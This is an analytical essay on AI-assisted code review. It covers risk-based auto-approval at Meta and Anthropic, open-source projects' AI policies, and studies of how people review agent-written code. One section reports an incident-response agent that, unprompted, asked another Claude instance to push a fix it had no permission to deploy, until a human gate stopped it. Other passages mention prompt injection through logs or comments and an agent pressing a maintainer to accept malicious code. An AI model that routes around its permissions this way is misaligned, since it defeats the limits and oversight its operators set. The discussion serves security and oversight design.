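| 10% (illustration) | 60% | 6.0 | 0.44 | 13.5 |
| 5% (measured) | 26.2% | 5.2 | 0.78 | 6.7 |
| 10% (measured) | 42.3% | 4.2 | 0.64 | 6.6 |
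| 50% (measured) | 88.5% | 1.8 | 0.23 | 7.7 |

At the P50 threshold, then, sorting by score alone could make the exempt half look nearly eight times as safe as the other half. The actual comparison is messier, because the changes RADAR does not review include many harmless ones that it excludes for other reasons. But RADAR also sorts by author, file, source and the AI reviewer's assessment, and it applies much stricter thresholds than P50 to some sources. Together these filters could account for all or only part of the fiftyfold gap, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

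The fiftyfold gap could exist even if RADAR made these changes more dangerous. Suppose that, with human review, the exempt changes would have caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other changes. If dropping human review doubled their incident rate, Meta would observe the one fiftieth it reports. Nothing suggests this happened, but the comparison can't rule it out.

The risk score has a related weakness. Abreu and colleagues trained the model on changes from 2022 and early 2023, when Meta's policy required people to review every change. A low score therefore meant that a change was unlikely to cause an incident after a colleague had reviewed it. Some changes may have been safe because they were simple, and others because reviewers reliably fixed them. Without human review, only the simple ones would stay safe. The researchers also warn that the model may need retraining as software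 development changes, and coding agents have changed it a great deal since 2023.

Meta's engineers acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that eligibility rules shifted during the rollout, and that their safety results are not a causal estimate. They also point out that teams may fix a fault without recording an incident, and may revert a harmless change as a precaution. Meta has a single large codebase with extensive automated tests and staged releases, so a company without these might see more failures from the same policy.

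Incidents and reverts also don't measure whether code stays easy to maintain. Meta did examine how review spreads knowledge, by analysing the network of people who see each other's code. It concluded that the loss of knowledge sharing is acceptable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those that people usually review, but that this could change as RADAR takes on more changes.

### How to measure the effect of removing the reviewer

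A fair test would randomly assign each change that RADAR would approve to either automatic approval or human review. The two groups would then be equally risky on average, so a difference in later incidents would show the effect of human review.

Meta has already run a similar trial on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly gave about half of them an extra reviewer, along with a warning if the author tried to merge without dealing with the risk. In the treated group, 13% more changes were abandoned and 9.56% more ended up below the high-risk threshold, while the time from publishing to merging rose by only 0.45%. These results suggest that more attention to risky changes adds little delay and is probably useful, but the trial measured behaviour and risk scores,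 so it doesn't show that the attention prevented incidents. It does show that Meta can randomise review without halting development.

A trial on low-risk changes would need to be far larger, because incidents among them are rare. Combining the 0.17% base rate with Meta's one-fiftieth figure gives about one incident per 29,000 changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual significance level, Meta would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group. At RADAR's peak volume, with about 60% of changes approved, this would take around three months, and people would have to review 700,000 changes that Meta believes don't need human review. Reverts are probably more common than incidents, so measuring them instead would be faster, though less direct.

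An easier option is to use Meta's move from a P25 to a P50 threshold, which made changes between those two percentiles eligible for automatic approval. Among changes that met all the other conditions, Meta could compare incidents and reverts in that band before and after the move. Other differences between the two periods could skew the results, but the comparison would involve similar changes with and without a human reviewer. It would also test the claim Meta most needs to support if it wants to keep widening the exemption.

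### Similar systems at other companies

Others are adopting the approach without waiting for such evidence. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers through a system called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight is an open-source adaptation of RADAR, but it operates on the kind of code that RADAR excludes. Limiting it to maintainers addresses one obvious danger, that it would approve a malicious change from a stranger. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic also ties human approval to risk.

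The language-learning company Duolingo uses an automated tool to assess the risk of each pull request. Deitke (2026), in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, says that merge times fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects. This is the company's own account, but it gives the actual times, which Meta's does not.

A threshold that works at one company may not suit another. Amazon's Prime Video blocks all changes during major live events, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that could let the safer ones through. On data from 2024, it had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788. At those rates, 1,000 changes at Prime Video would include about 50 that cause incidents, and the model would clear roughly 11 of them. About 1.1% of the changes it cleared would therefore cause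 incidents, more than six times the average rate in Meta's test data, though the two companies may define incidents differently. Prime Video plans to run the model in *shadow mode* during live events, recording what it would have approved without letting it approve anything.

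## How Anthropic's Claude Code team decides when a person must approve

The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. When an engineer asks Claude for a bug fix and merges the result, a second person may not need to look at it. This goes further than Meta, which started from the rule that a person reads every change and then made exceptions for the safest ones.

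Wang (2026) explained the process on 15 October with two colleagues, Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. The review may therefore not be fully independent. Anthropic also sells a version of its AI reviewer, so it benefits if other companies copy the process.

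### More changes than people can read

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September into its *monorepo*, a single codebase that holds many projects. Spending just five minutes reviewing each change would have required about 26 people working full-time in May and more than 310 in September. Anthropic expects further growth, because each bottleneck it removes leads to more code.

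The September figure looks like a peak. The company's chart, described in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May average. These figures don't include changes to Claude Code, which has a separate repository.

### From the first check to the approval decision

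The team does most of its reviewing before anyone opens a pull request. Claude runs the tests, the build and a *linter* (a program that flags style problems and common mistakes) and shows the engineer the output. For a visual change, it can also supply a screenshot to compare with the design. A second agent then reads the edits without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote them.

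Once a pull request is open, CI builds and packages the program and tests it on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge. Several AI reviewers search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Only findings with enough votes appear as comments, according to a summary of the post by the Japanese technology site @IT. A separate AI review looks for security problems. The change can't merge until someone has fixed every finding or closed it with a reason. One internal change went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight.

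A classifier also reads the change and assigns it to a risk tier, which sets how many people must approve it:

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
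| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

The numbers refer to human approvers, so a favourable AI review can't replace a human approval. A medium-risk change that passes every automated check still needs a person's approval.

The low tier can include changes with serious bugs. A *feature flag* lets the team turn part of the program on or off without releasing a new version. Code behind a flag is no more likely to be correct, but the team can switch it off quickly if it fails. In the cost comparison that Monperrus's argument implies, a flag lowers the loss *L* and leaves the chance of a defect *p* unchanged.

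A second classifier then checks whether a change needs another person even though its tier doesn't require one. Suppose that, of the changes that need a person, the first classifier wrongly exempts 10% and the second misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, 2% of these changes go through without one. If the same features fool both classifiers, the second could catch none of the first's mistakes, and the figure could be as high as 10%.

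Changes to some file paths always need a person's approval, regardless of the classifiers' results. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July, Cat Wu said that a *code owner*, the person responsible for part of the codebase, manually reviews the most critical changes to the core of Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar gave the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. A rule based on file paths is crude, but it still applies when a change has a misleading description or contains a hidden instruction.

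Anthropic built a similar rule into `/ship`, a command that lets customers hand a pull request to Claude. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command won't commit edits to files that set rules for agents or to anything in the GitHub settings folder. An agent that could change those files could weaken the checks on its own work.

In the online shop, the fix that strips spaces from discount codes would probably count as an ordinary product change and need one approval. If it were behind a flag, it might count as low-risk and merge without anyone asking the marketing manager about two-word codes, unless the second classifier required human approval.

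Wu said the team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch 100% of the issues in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review there. When a change later caused an incident, the team added it to the reviewer's test cases. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the 100% can only count issues that somebody noticed. Once people stop reading those files, the team can no longer make the comparison with human review that justified the exemption, unless it keeps checking a sample.

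### After approval

An approved change enters a *merge queue*, which applies it to the latest shared code and runs the checks again. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. For example, one developer at the shop might rename the discount lookup while another adds a page that calls it by the old name.

Anthropic's monorepo is too busy for such a queue. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, thousands of changes merge there in parallel, so the company concentrates on tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. The Claude Code team's process therefore differs from the company's in more than scale.

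Anthropic's employees usually get new behaviour first, behind a feature flag. The public release goes to a "latest" channel and then to a "stable" one. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for reverts and incidents, and can turn off the flag, release a fix or roll back. Under a norm the team calls "You land it, you own it", whoever merged a small or medium change usually fixes it if it breaks.

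The team does not yet have a mechanism that automatically tightens the approval rules when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

Anthropic has been slower to offer automatic approval to customers. In March, its commercial reviewer left every approval to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. By late November, the company was testing Claude Approvals, which can approve changes under rules the customer sets. Anthropic's training guide, *ai in the pr review loop*, tells customers to require a code owner's approval.

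### What the June to September figures can show

Merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Wang. This is evidence that quality need not collapse as agents write more code and people read less of it. However, the number of reverts may not have fallen. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60.

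The share could fall without any improvement in the checks. Continuing the invented example, suppose the team merged the same 1,000 ordinary changes in September and reverted 50 of them, but also merged 1,000 documentation changes written by agents and reverted 10. The overall revert rate would fall from 5% to 3%, although ordinary changes were just as risky as before.

Claude also changed. Willison's version of the merge chart marks the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's engineers may have had these models earlier, so the dates are approximate. A model that writes fewer bugs would lower the revert rate even if every layer of review stayed the same. The team was also revising its AI reviewer.

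Reverts are also an incomplete measure of failure. An engineer can deal with a bad change by turning off a flag or releasing a fix instead of reverting it, so heavier use of flags would lower the revert rate even if just as many changes were bad. When the post appeared, the June changes had been in the codebase for about four months, but some of the September changes had been there for only a few weeks. Unless the team counted reverts within a fixed period after each merge, the later changes had less time to go wrong.

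June is also an imperfect baseline. Wu said in early July that Claude already fully reviewed changes to the outer layers of the product, so the figures compare two stages of a gradual shift rather than changes with and without a human reviewer.

Another Anthropic project had good results with more human approval. During a two-week effort in August to speed up the claude.ai website and the desktop app, engineers merged over 3,000 changes that Claude had written. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that people approved every change and that, according to the team, none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. At around 300 approvals per working day, some may have been quick. The engineers also used nearly 200 flags and released the riskiest changes to employees first. Flags and staged releases could explain much of both teams' success,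 regardless of their approval rules.

The Claude Code team could learn more by publishing revert rates for each tier and sending a random sample of low-risk changes to a human reviewer. In incident reviews, the team already asks which layer should have caught each problem. Counting the answers would show where the layers fail, but not how many problems each one stops. Even then, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now write, review and approve its own code* rightly cautions that other teams may not get Anthropic's results. Few teams have so many coworkers who can test each new feature of a coding tool.

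### Auditing the automatic approvals

In August 2026, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described company-wide safeguards in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. He has to plan for attacks as well as honest mistakes. An attacker might use hidden instructions to make an agent introduce malicious code, or plant malicious code in an outside library that the agent trusts.

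Each new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, where it posts comments for people to approve and has no authority. Meanwhile, the security team tries to sneak malicious changes past it. Once the team trusts the reviewer, the company logs every automatic approval with the signals and reasoning behind it. Those logs go to the system the security team uses to detect intruders, and the team treats agents as a new kind of insider threat.

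People then audit a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards the risky ones. Suppose agents approve 10,000 changes in a month, 20 of which should have been rejected. Auditors who read 200 changes at random would find 0.4 bad ones on average, so in most months they would find none. Suppose also that the riskiest 500 changes contain five of the 20, roughly the concentration that Abreu and colleagues measured at Meta. Auditors who read 200 changes from that group would find two bad ones on average, assuming they recognised each one.

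But then they would never see the other 15 bad changes, which had wrongly received low risk scores. A good audit therefore also samples changes that look harmless. A fault found there should count for more in the estimate of the total number of faults, because each change the auditors read represents many that they didn't. Clinton doesn't give the size of Anthropic's sample or the error rate found in it. That rate would be the best available evidence on whether the exemptions are safe.

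Clinton says that human accountability remains central. But for code that Claude reviews and merges, much of the human review he describes happens after approval. An audit can show that a reviewer needs fixing, but by then the bad change may already have reached customers.

### The agent that asked another agent for help

Clinton also describes a failure of Anthropic's own controls. When an alert signals a problem in a live service, an incident-response agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. It can't deploy the fix. Anthropic gave it permission only to write new documents, post in company channels and read the production logs.

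After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude instance on Slack without anyone telling it to. The second agent could write code, and the first asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt.

The first agent could read logs and send messages, and the second could act on messages and write code. Together, without breaking into anything, they had a route from the logs to the codebase that neither had alone. An attacker could also use such a route, since logs often contain text that outsiders typed, which might include instructions to a model.

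Clinton concluded that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the agent's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. An agent's access includes the other agents it can reach. The upgrade shows why this matters, because the agent's behaviour changed while its permissions stayed the same. A reviewer that passed its trial before an upgrade may need another trial afterwards. Wu says the Claude Code team runs its full set of test cases before it adopts a new model. Those tests should catch known weaknesses but might miss a new behaviour like this one.

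Anthropic rightly presents the case as a success for its human gate, but the gate worked because the change required human approval. Clinton doesn't say how risky the fix was or which codebase it was for. If a similar request produced a low-tier change and the automated reviews found no problems, no person would have to approve it.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

Human review also spreads knowledge of the code. According to @IT, nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team thinks nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand part of the codebase asks Claude to write an explanation, which takes a few minutes. The team says the explanation accurately reflects the current code, unlike most documentation.

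InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that practitioners are testing the claim that nobody needs a complete mental model of Claude Code. The headline omits "complete", which makes the position sound more extreme than it is. Few people have ever held all of a large program in their heads. It matters more whether somebody understands each part well enough to notice a wrong explanation. Code owners probably understand the core of Claude Code that well. In the outer layers, where a change may merge without a second person reading it, Claude's explanation may be the only one available.

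A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to mislead intuition. Compared with people who had no AI, those with an assistant scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 lower when it was wrong. The participants evidently found it hard to tell when to distrust the assistant, though puzzles aren't codebases, and an engineer can test an explanation by running the program.

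Clubic cites the study in an article about Osmani, who helped write the Claude Code post. Osmani had earlier blamed the failure of Horthy's factory on code that nobody understood. He calls this problem "cognitive debt" and warns that it becomes visible only when someone has to modify the system. He wants to keep using agents, but he recommends writing some code without them every week, and he decides himself whether software is ready to ship.

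His two positions are compatible if engineers can rebuild their understanding whenever they need it. The Claude Code team is well placed to do that because it has code owners for the critical parts and early access to Anthropic's models, but other teams may not be. *Agentic Code Review*, which Osmani published in June as addyo, contrasts a side project for a dozen users with a ten-year-old business system and argues that advice for one rarely suits the other.

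GitHub expects more of individual developers. Under its guidance, anyone who commits code is responsible for it and for understanding what it does, even if an AI wrote it. To meet that standard, a developer has to read a change before merging it but doesn't need to know the rest of the program.

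## The case for keeping a person answerable for every change

Several large open-source projects go further than GitHub's guidance that whoever commits code must understand it and answer for it. Their maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, receive code from strangers and can't make those strangers come back to repair it. Most of the projects with an AI policy let contributors use AI, but they want a person to answer for each change.

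They argue that a person must read the code, understand it and answer for it. These are three separate requirements, and a person can meet one without meeting the others. A developer at the online shop could read the line that strips spaces from discount codes but not understand the change, because she doesn't realise that the gift-card page uses the same function. A manager could put his name on the change without opening the file. He would be answerable if it failed, but he would not have caught any mistakes.

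One person can also carry all three duties. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described such an arrangement in a conference interview published by O'Reilly. For most changes, she said, the human reviewer assumes that the code works and skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles. The author owns the change from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release, and for now must understand every line an agent wrote. A team can therefore keep someone answerable without a careful second reader, though open-source projects usually want both.

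### What LLVM and the Linux kernel require

The LLVM project, which develops compiler tools used by many programming languages, makes all three claims and applies them to the contributor. People may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The contributor always counts as the author and is fully accountable. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, as well as AI reviewers whose comments no person has checked. It has made one exception, for a bot that helps maintain a set of build files.

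The main reason to keep a person answerable for every change is that review takes maintainers' time. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. Suppose an agent produces a change in five minutes and a maintainer needs half an hour to review it. Ten such changes take the contributor less than an hour and the maintainer five hours. If the contributor must also read each change for half an hour, the ten take them almost six hours, and they will probably send fewer.

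The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a change to review all the AI-written code in it and take full responsibility for the change. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. An agent may find and reproduce a bug, then write and test a fix, but it must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

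These rules grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who treated human accountability as non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The version released with Linux 7.0 also had contributors name the AI tool and model they had used. In July, Brauner replaced the names with the general label "LLM" (*coding-assistants*, 2026) because he considered them free advertising for proprietary software companies. The current document has no such label, but the rules on human responsibility stayed the same throughout.

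Maintainers can't easily tell whether a contributor has obeyed such a rule, because anyone can sign for a change after glancing at it. Sasha Levin promised the meeting a written policy but did not commit to enforcing it. LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions gives maintainers a better test, since someone who has not understood a change will struggle to explain it. But a contributor could still paste the question into a model and send back its answer.

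Other projects have adopted different policies. GCC, another compiler, announced in July that it would decline contributions containing more than about 15 lines of model-written material, with a possible exception for tests (lechynte, *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, 2026). At GDAL, a geographic data library, Rouault declared the project's AI policy a failure (*AI/LLM tool policy*, 2026). He said he could not cope with the mental strain of reviewing model output and expected to stop.

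Most projects have no formal rule on AI-assisted contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

### Must someone answer for a review too?

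The developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, spent much of July 2026 discussing whether a person must answer for an AI-written review if a person must answer for AI-written code. The other projects' rules address this question only briefly.

Peyton Jones (2026), one of Haskell's designers, circulated a draft policy on 10 July that would require contributors to take responsibility for every line and declare any model-generated material they asked others to review. He later explained that a declaration gave reviewers context and was not an admission of weakness. After another developer pointed out that the draft did not cover AI review, the draft gained a rule making reviewers responsible for every line of their reviews, including lines a model wrote.

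Jakobi's proposal in *LLM-generated code review as a service* would break this rule. On request, he would have a model review a change and post the result unedited, labelled with the model and the prompt. He would not vouch for the findings, and nobody would have to act on them or even read them. He wanted to catch bugs before human reviewers spent time on them. If he had to check every finding himself, he could offer reviews only for the parts of the compiler he already knew, and the complex changes that most needed extra checking would get none.

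Kopnicky (2026) had been using Claude Code for reviews and found that most of the issues it reported were legitimate. But some were mistaken, and when he read the code himself he often found major problems it had missed. He wanted someone to take responsibility for each review, though he accepted Jakobi's plan once he understood that the AI reviews would be optional extras. Tom (2026), another participant, was at first horrified by the idea of a review nobody answered for. He came to favour a compromise in which reviewers may use AI as a first check but must understand and take responsibility for any bug it reports.

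Zubin Duggal opposed the service outright. He argued that review builds a shared understanding of the code among the people who work on it, whereas whatever a model works out is lost when its session ends. He also feared that bots would end up replying to each other and that attackers could use comments for prompt injection. He would still allow some approved bots, such as one that finds the change that introduced a fault, or one that shrinks a failing example and posts it after a deterministic system has verified it. Cheng Shao found AI reviews very useful in his own work, but thought they were too noisy to post where human reviewers were trying to concentrate.

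Jakobi was not asking GHC to merge code without a human reviewer, so under his proposal a person would still be accountable for the change itself. An unchecked comment is also less dangerous than an unchecked change, because it does nothing until someone acts on it, but people still have to spend time working out whether it is right. Kernel developers had already argued about who should spend that time. Alden (2026), in *The role of LLMs in patch review*, reports that in March the maintainer Andrew Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to comments from Sashiko, an AI reviewer, and that other maintainers objected.

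Jakobi (2026) has since started building a tool for GHC in which one agent looks for faults and another checks each finding. Anthropic, which sells the models, is giving him six months' free use of them.

### What a person can add

Supporters argue that a reviewer may know what a change is for even when the code doesn't show it. In the shop, a colleague who has worked with the marketing manager may know whether "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10" are different offers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 158 respondents explained why they found AI-written changes harder to approve. About 40% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its constraints, and about 30% said they couldn't tell what the change was meant to do or whether the person who submitted it understood it.

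It would help if a team wrote more of this background down and let agents check the code against it, but people often remember a requirement only when they see something that violates it. This argument favours a reviewer who knows the background, though. A reviewer picked because he is free may know no more about the two discount codes than the agent does.

A person can also ask whether the change should exist. An agent told to add a feature will usually try to add it, whereas a maintainer may refuse working code because someone would have to maintain it for years. Sebastian Graf (2026), a GHC developer who directs models to write code, treats output he hasn't reviewed as a design sketch that nobody should merge. But a maintainer can often read a short description and decide whether a feature is worth having before an agent writes any code. The need for this judgment is therefore a good argument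 for having a person approve the purpose of a change, but a weaker one for having a person read every line.

Wu told O'Reilly that she expects engineers to understand every line so that they can prevent unknown security vulnerabilities and respond quickly to incidents. Her team also relies on Claude to explain unfamiliar code. That may be enough when the explanation is right and there is time to test it, but during an outage the explanation may be wrong and there may be no time to check. Horthy's failed factory also supports the case for understanding the code, but neither he nor Wu compares how long it takes to repair code that people understood and code they didn't.

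### How people review agent-written changes

Supporters of accountability describe what reviewers should do, while *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines their recorded activity on 33,596 agent-written changes in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of the 12,975 changes with a recorded review, 58.77% had reviews involving only agents, 10.14% only people, and 31.09% both.

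These percentages leave out the 20,621 changes with no recorded review. The table includes them, and it adds a comparison between agent-written and human-written changes from repositories that had both:

| Changes | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by agents | Some human participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all repositories studied | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
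| Human-written, same repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In the same repositories, people visibly took part in about 30% of both human-written and agent-written changes. The lack of human review therefore seems to depend more on how these projects work than on who wrote the code. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

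Duma and colleagues could count only recorded activity. If a maintainer read a change carefully and merged it without comment, the change counted as having no review, but a comment that said only "thanks" counted as human participation. The totals also combine merged and unmerged changes. The study shows that visible human review is uncommon in these projects, but not how much of the merged code nobody read.

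People who review agent-written code report being stricter with it. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Nearly 65% had less initial trust in the AI-written ones. Tests of the risky behaviour were what usually persuaded 41.0% to approve human-written changes, but only 23.8% said the same for AI-written ones. For their own reasoning through the critical cases, the shares were 28.5% and 55.2%. If they ran out of time to verify part of a change, 19.4% said they would block it if a person had written it, and 43.9% if AI had.

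The answers also show why reviewers want a person to be answerable for the code. When judging an AI-written change, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the model, while 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. For AI-written changes, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review, twice the share for human-written changes.

Reviewers may not act the way they say they do. Some respondents were invited because they had posted review comments on GitHub, so the survey probably over-represents people who take review seriously. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed edits. Labelling an edit as human-written or AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was more complex.

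In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, an agent pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and he refused. This shows that a person with authority over a project can resist such pressure, but a single trial can't show how often maintainers would. The test also doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have given in.

### Who bears the cost

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the other paper by Rahman and colleagues, apparently draws on the same 239 responses, so it adds detail but no independent confirmation. Almost 78% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Many had responded by asking more of contributors before starting a review. Two thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About 65% were likely to postpone or skip an AI-written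 change if its description was vague, and 51% if it was very large and the author had not divided it into clear parts.

Respondents' willingness to accept a change without further explanation depended on the kind of change. If a cleanup passed its tests, 86.2% would probably accept it without further explanation when a human had written it, and 73.6% when AI had. For a reorganisation of the code that supposedly left its behaviour unchanged, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. For security-sensitive code, they were 8.4% and 5.4%. The gaps between the human and AI figures may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the questions about AI-written code always came second and had slightly different wording. But whether the author was human or AI, these reviewers already ask for less explanation on the kinds of routine work that Meta exempts.

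New contributors may also be worse off. Some respondents had stopped writing long educational comments on changes that looked like unedited model output, and now first ask the contributor to show that they understand the code. That protects the reviewer's time, but a beginner who used AI and tried hard to understand the result may get less help. LLVM tries to protect beginners by forbidding AI use on the simple tasks it sets aside for them to learn from.

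### When approval becomes a formality

The strongest objection to requiring a person's approval on every change is that nobody can read that much code. Monperrus made this point about reviewers in general, but it is a particular problem for an approval rule, because people can approve changes without reading them. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, argues that this is already happening. He works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and he wants teams to rely on automated checks in the release process. He would still use human reviewers to reject wrong approaches and train junior engineers, but he doesn't believe they can catch every bug in a 40,000-line change.

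Better agents don't remove the problem. Bristowe cites Daniel Stenberg, creator of the widely used download tool curl, who has found that AI-written contributions have gone from very poor to good but now arrive faster than his team can review them.

Suppose five maintainers can each spend 40 minutes a day on review, and a careful reading takes ten minutes. They can read 20 changes a day. If contributors with agents send 100 a day and the maintainers try to review them all, each change gets two minutes. A rule that a person must approve every change doesn't give the maintainers more time. It may do harm, because the record will show that someone checked code that nobody had time to understand.

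People who want a person answerable for every change reply that the maintainers should merge 20 changes and leave the rest. They take a full review queue as a sign that the project is accepting more code than anyone can answer for, and they want fewer and smaller changes. LLVM already works this way to some extent. It advises new contributors to start small, and if a change takes a lot of the maintainers' time, they can require the contributor to make it smaller, simpler or more useful before they spend more time on it. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents proposed limiting how many AI-written changes a contributor may have open at once.

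Reasonable evidence suggests that smaller changes get better review. Czerwonka and colleagues found fewer useful comments on changes that touched many files, and the developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment made more mistakes on complex code. But Bristowe points out that cutting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 pieces of ten lines would not help, since a reviewer could read every piece and still not know whether the whole change was a good idea. Splitting helps only if each piece makes sense on its own and the total amount of code falls to what the reviewers can read.

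That means turning away some useful work. An open-source project can do that because it has no obligation to merge anything. A company that merges thousands of changes a day would lose much of the speed it wanted from agents by doing the same. It could instead name a person for each change without expecting that person to read the change closely. This would settle who has to deal with a failure but would do little to prevent one.

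## Do AI reviewers find the defects that matter?

If the person responsible for a code change doesn't read it closely, something else has to find the defects, and companies increasingly use an AI reviewer for this. Whether the AI reviewer is enough on its own depends mainly on how many defects it misses. Most published figures, from both companies and university researchers, don't measure this.

### How Cloudflare's reviewer works

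Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a working AI reviewer. The company first tried existing AI review tools, but they weren't flexible enough for an organisation of its size. Next, its engineers sent a model the edited lines and asked it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

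Cloudflare's engineers then divided the work among up to seven agents with narrow instructions. The agents cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and whether the written instructions for coding agents are up to date. They work in parallel, and each can open other files and search the codebase. Each agent labels its findings as critical, warnings or suggestions.

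A coordinator, which usually runs on a stronger model, then merges duplicate findings, drops those that look speculative or wrong, and checks uncertain ones against the source code. It posts a single comment and decides whether to approve the change. A critical finding blocks the merge, but one warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't, because Cloudflare set the rules to favour approval.

The instructions also list what to ignore. For example, the security agent must not report theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions, because developers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that gives too many speculative warnings. But the agent also won't report the occasional unlikely risk that turns out to be real.

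A change of ten lines or fewer gets only one general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model, unless a file's name suggests that it deals with security. The online shop's discount-code fix would probably get this lightest level of review.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The median review took under four minutes, and the average cost was $1.19. The coordinator mainly used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, while the specialists with more demanding tasks mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

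Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used the emergency override on only 0.6% of changes. But developers can also reply "won't fix" to a finding, and the system will treat it as resolved, so many disagreements may never require the override. The figure also can't reflect bugs that the agents didn't report, and Cloudflare publishes no estimate of how many there were.

### Why a gate depends on recall

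Suppose a change contains ten defects, and an AI reviewer reports five problems, four of which are real. Its precision is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and its recall is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The developer can dispute the false alarm, but the review gives no sign of the six defects it missed.

While a person still reviews the change, low recall is tolerable, since that person may catch some of the six. If the AI reviewer is the only one reading the code, all six go through unless a test happens to fail. In the cost comparison based on Monperrus's argument, *p* was the chance that a change still contains a serious defect after the agents have checked it. If 5% of changes start with a serious defect and the reviewer finds 60% of them, *p* is 5% × 0.4, or 2%. If it finds only 40%, *p* rises to 3%. (These inputs are invented.)

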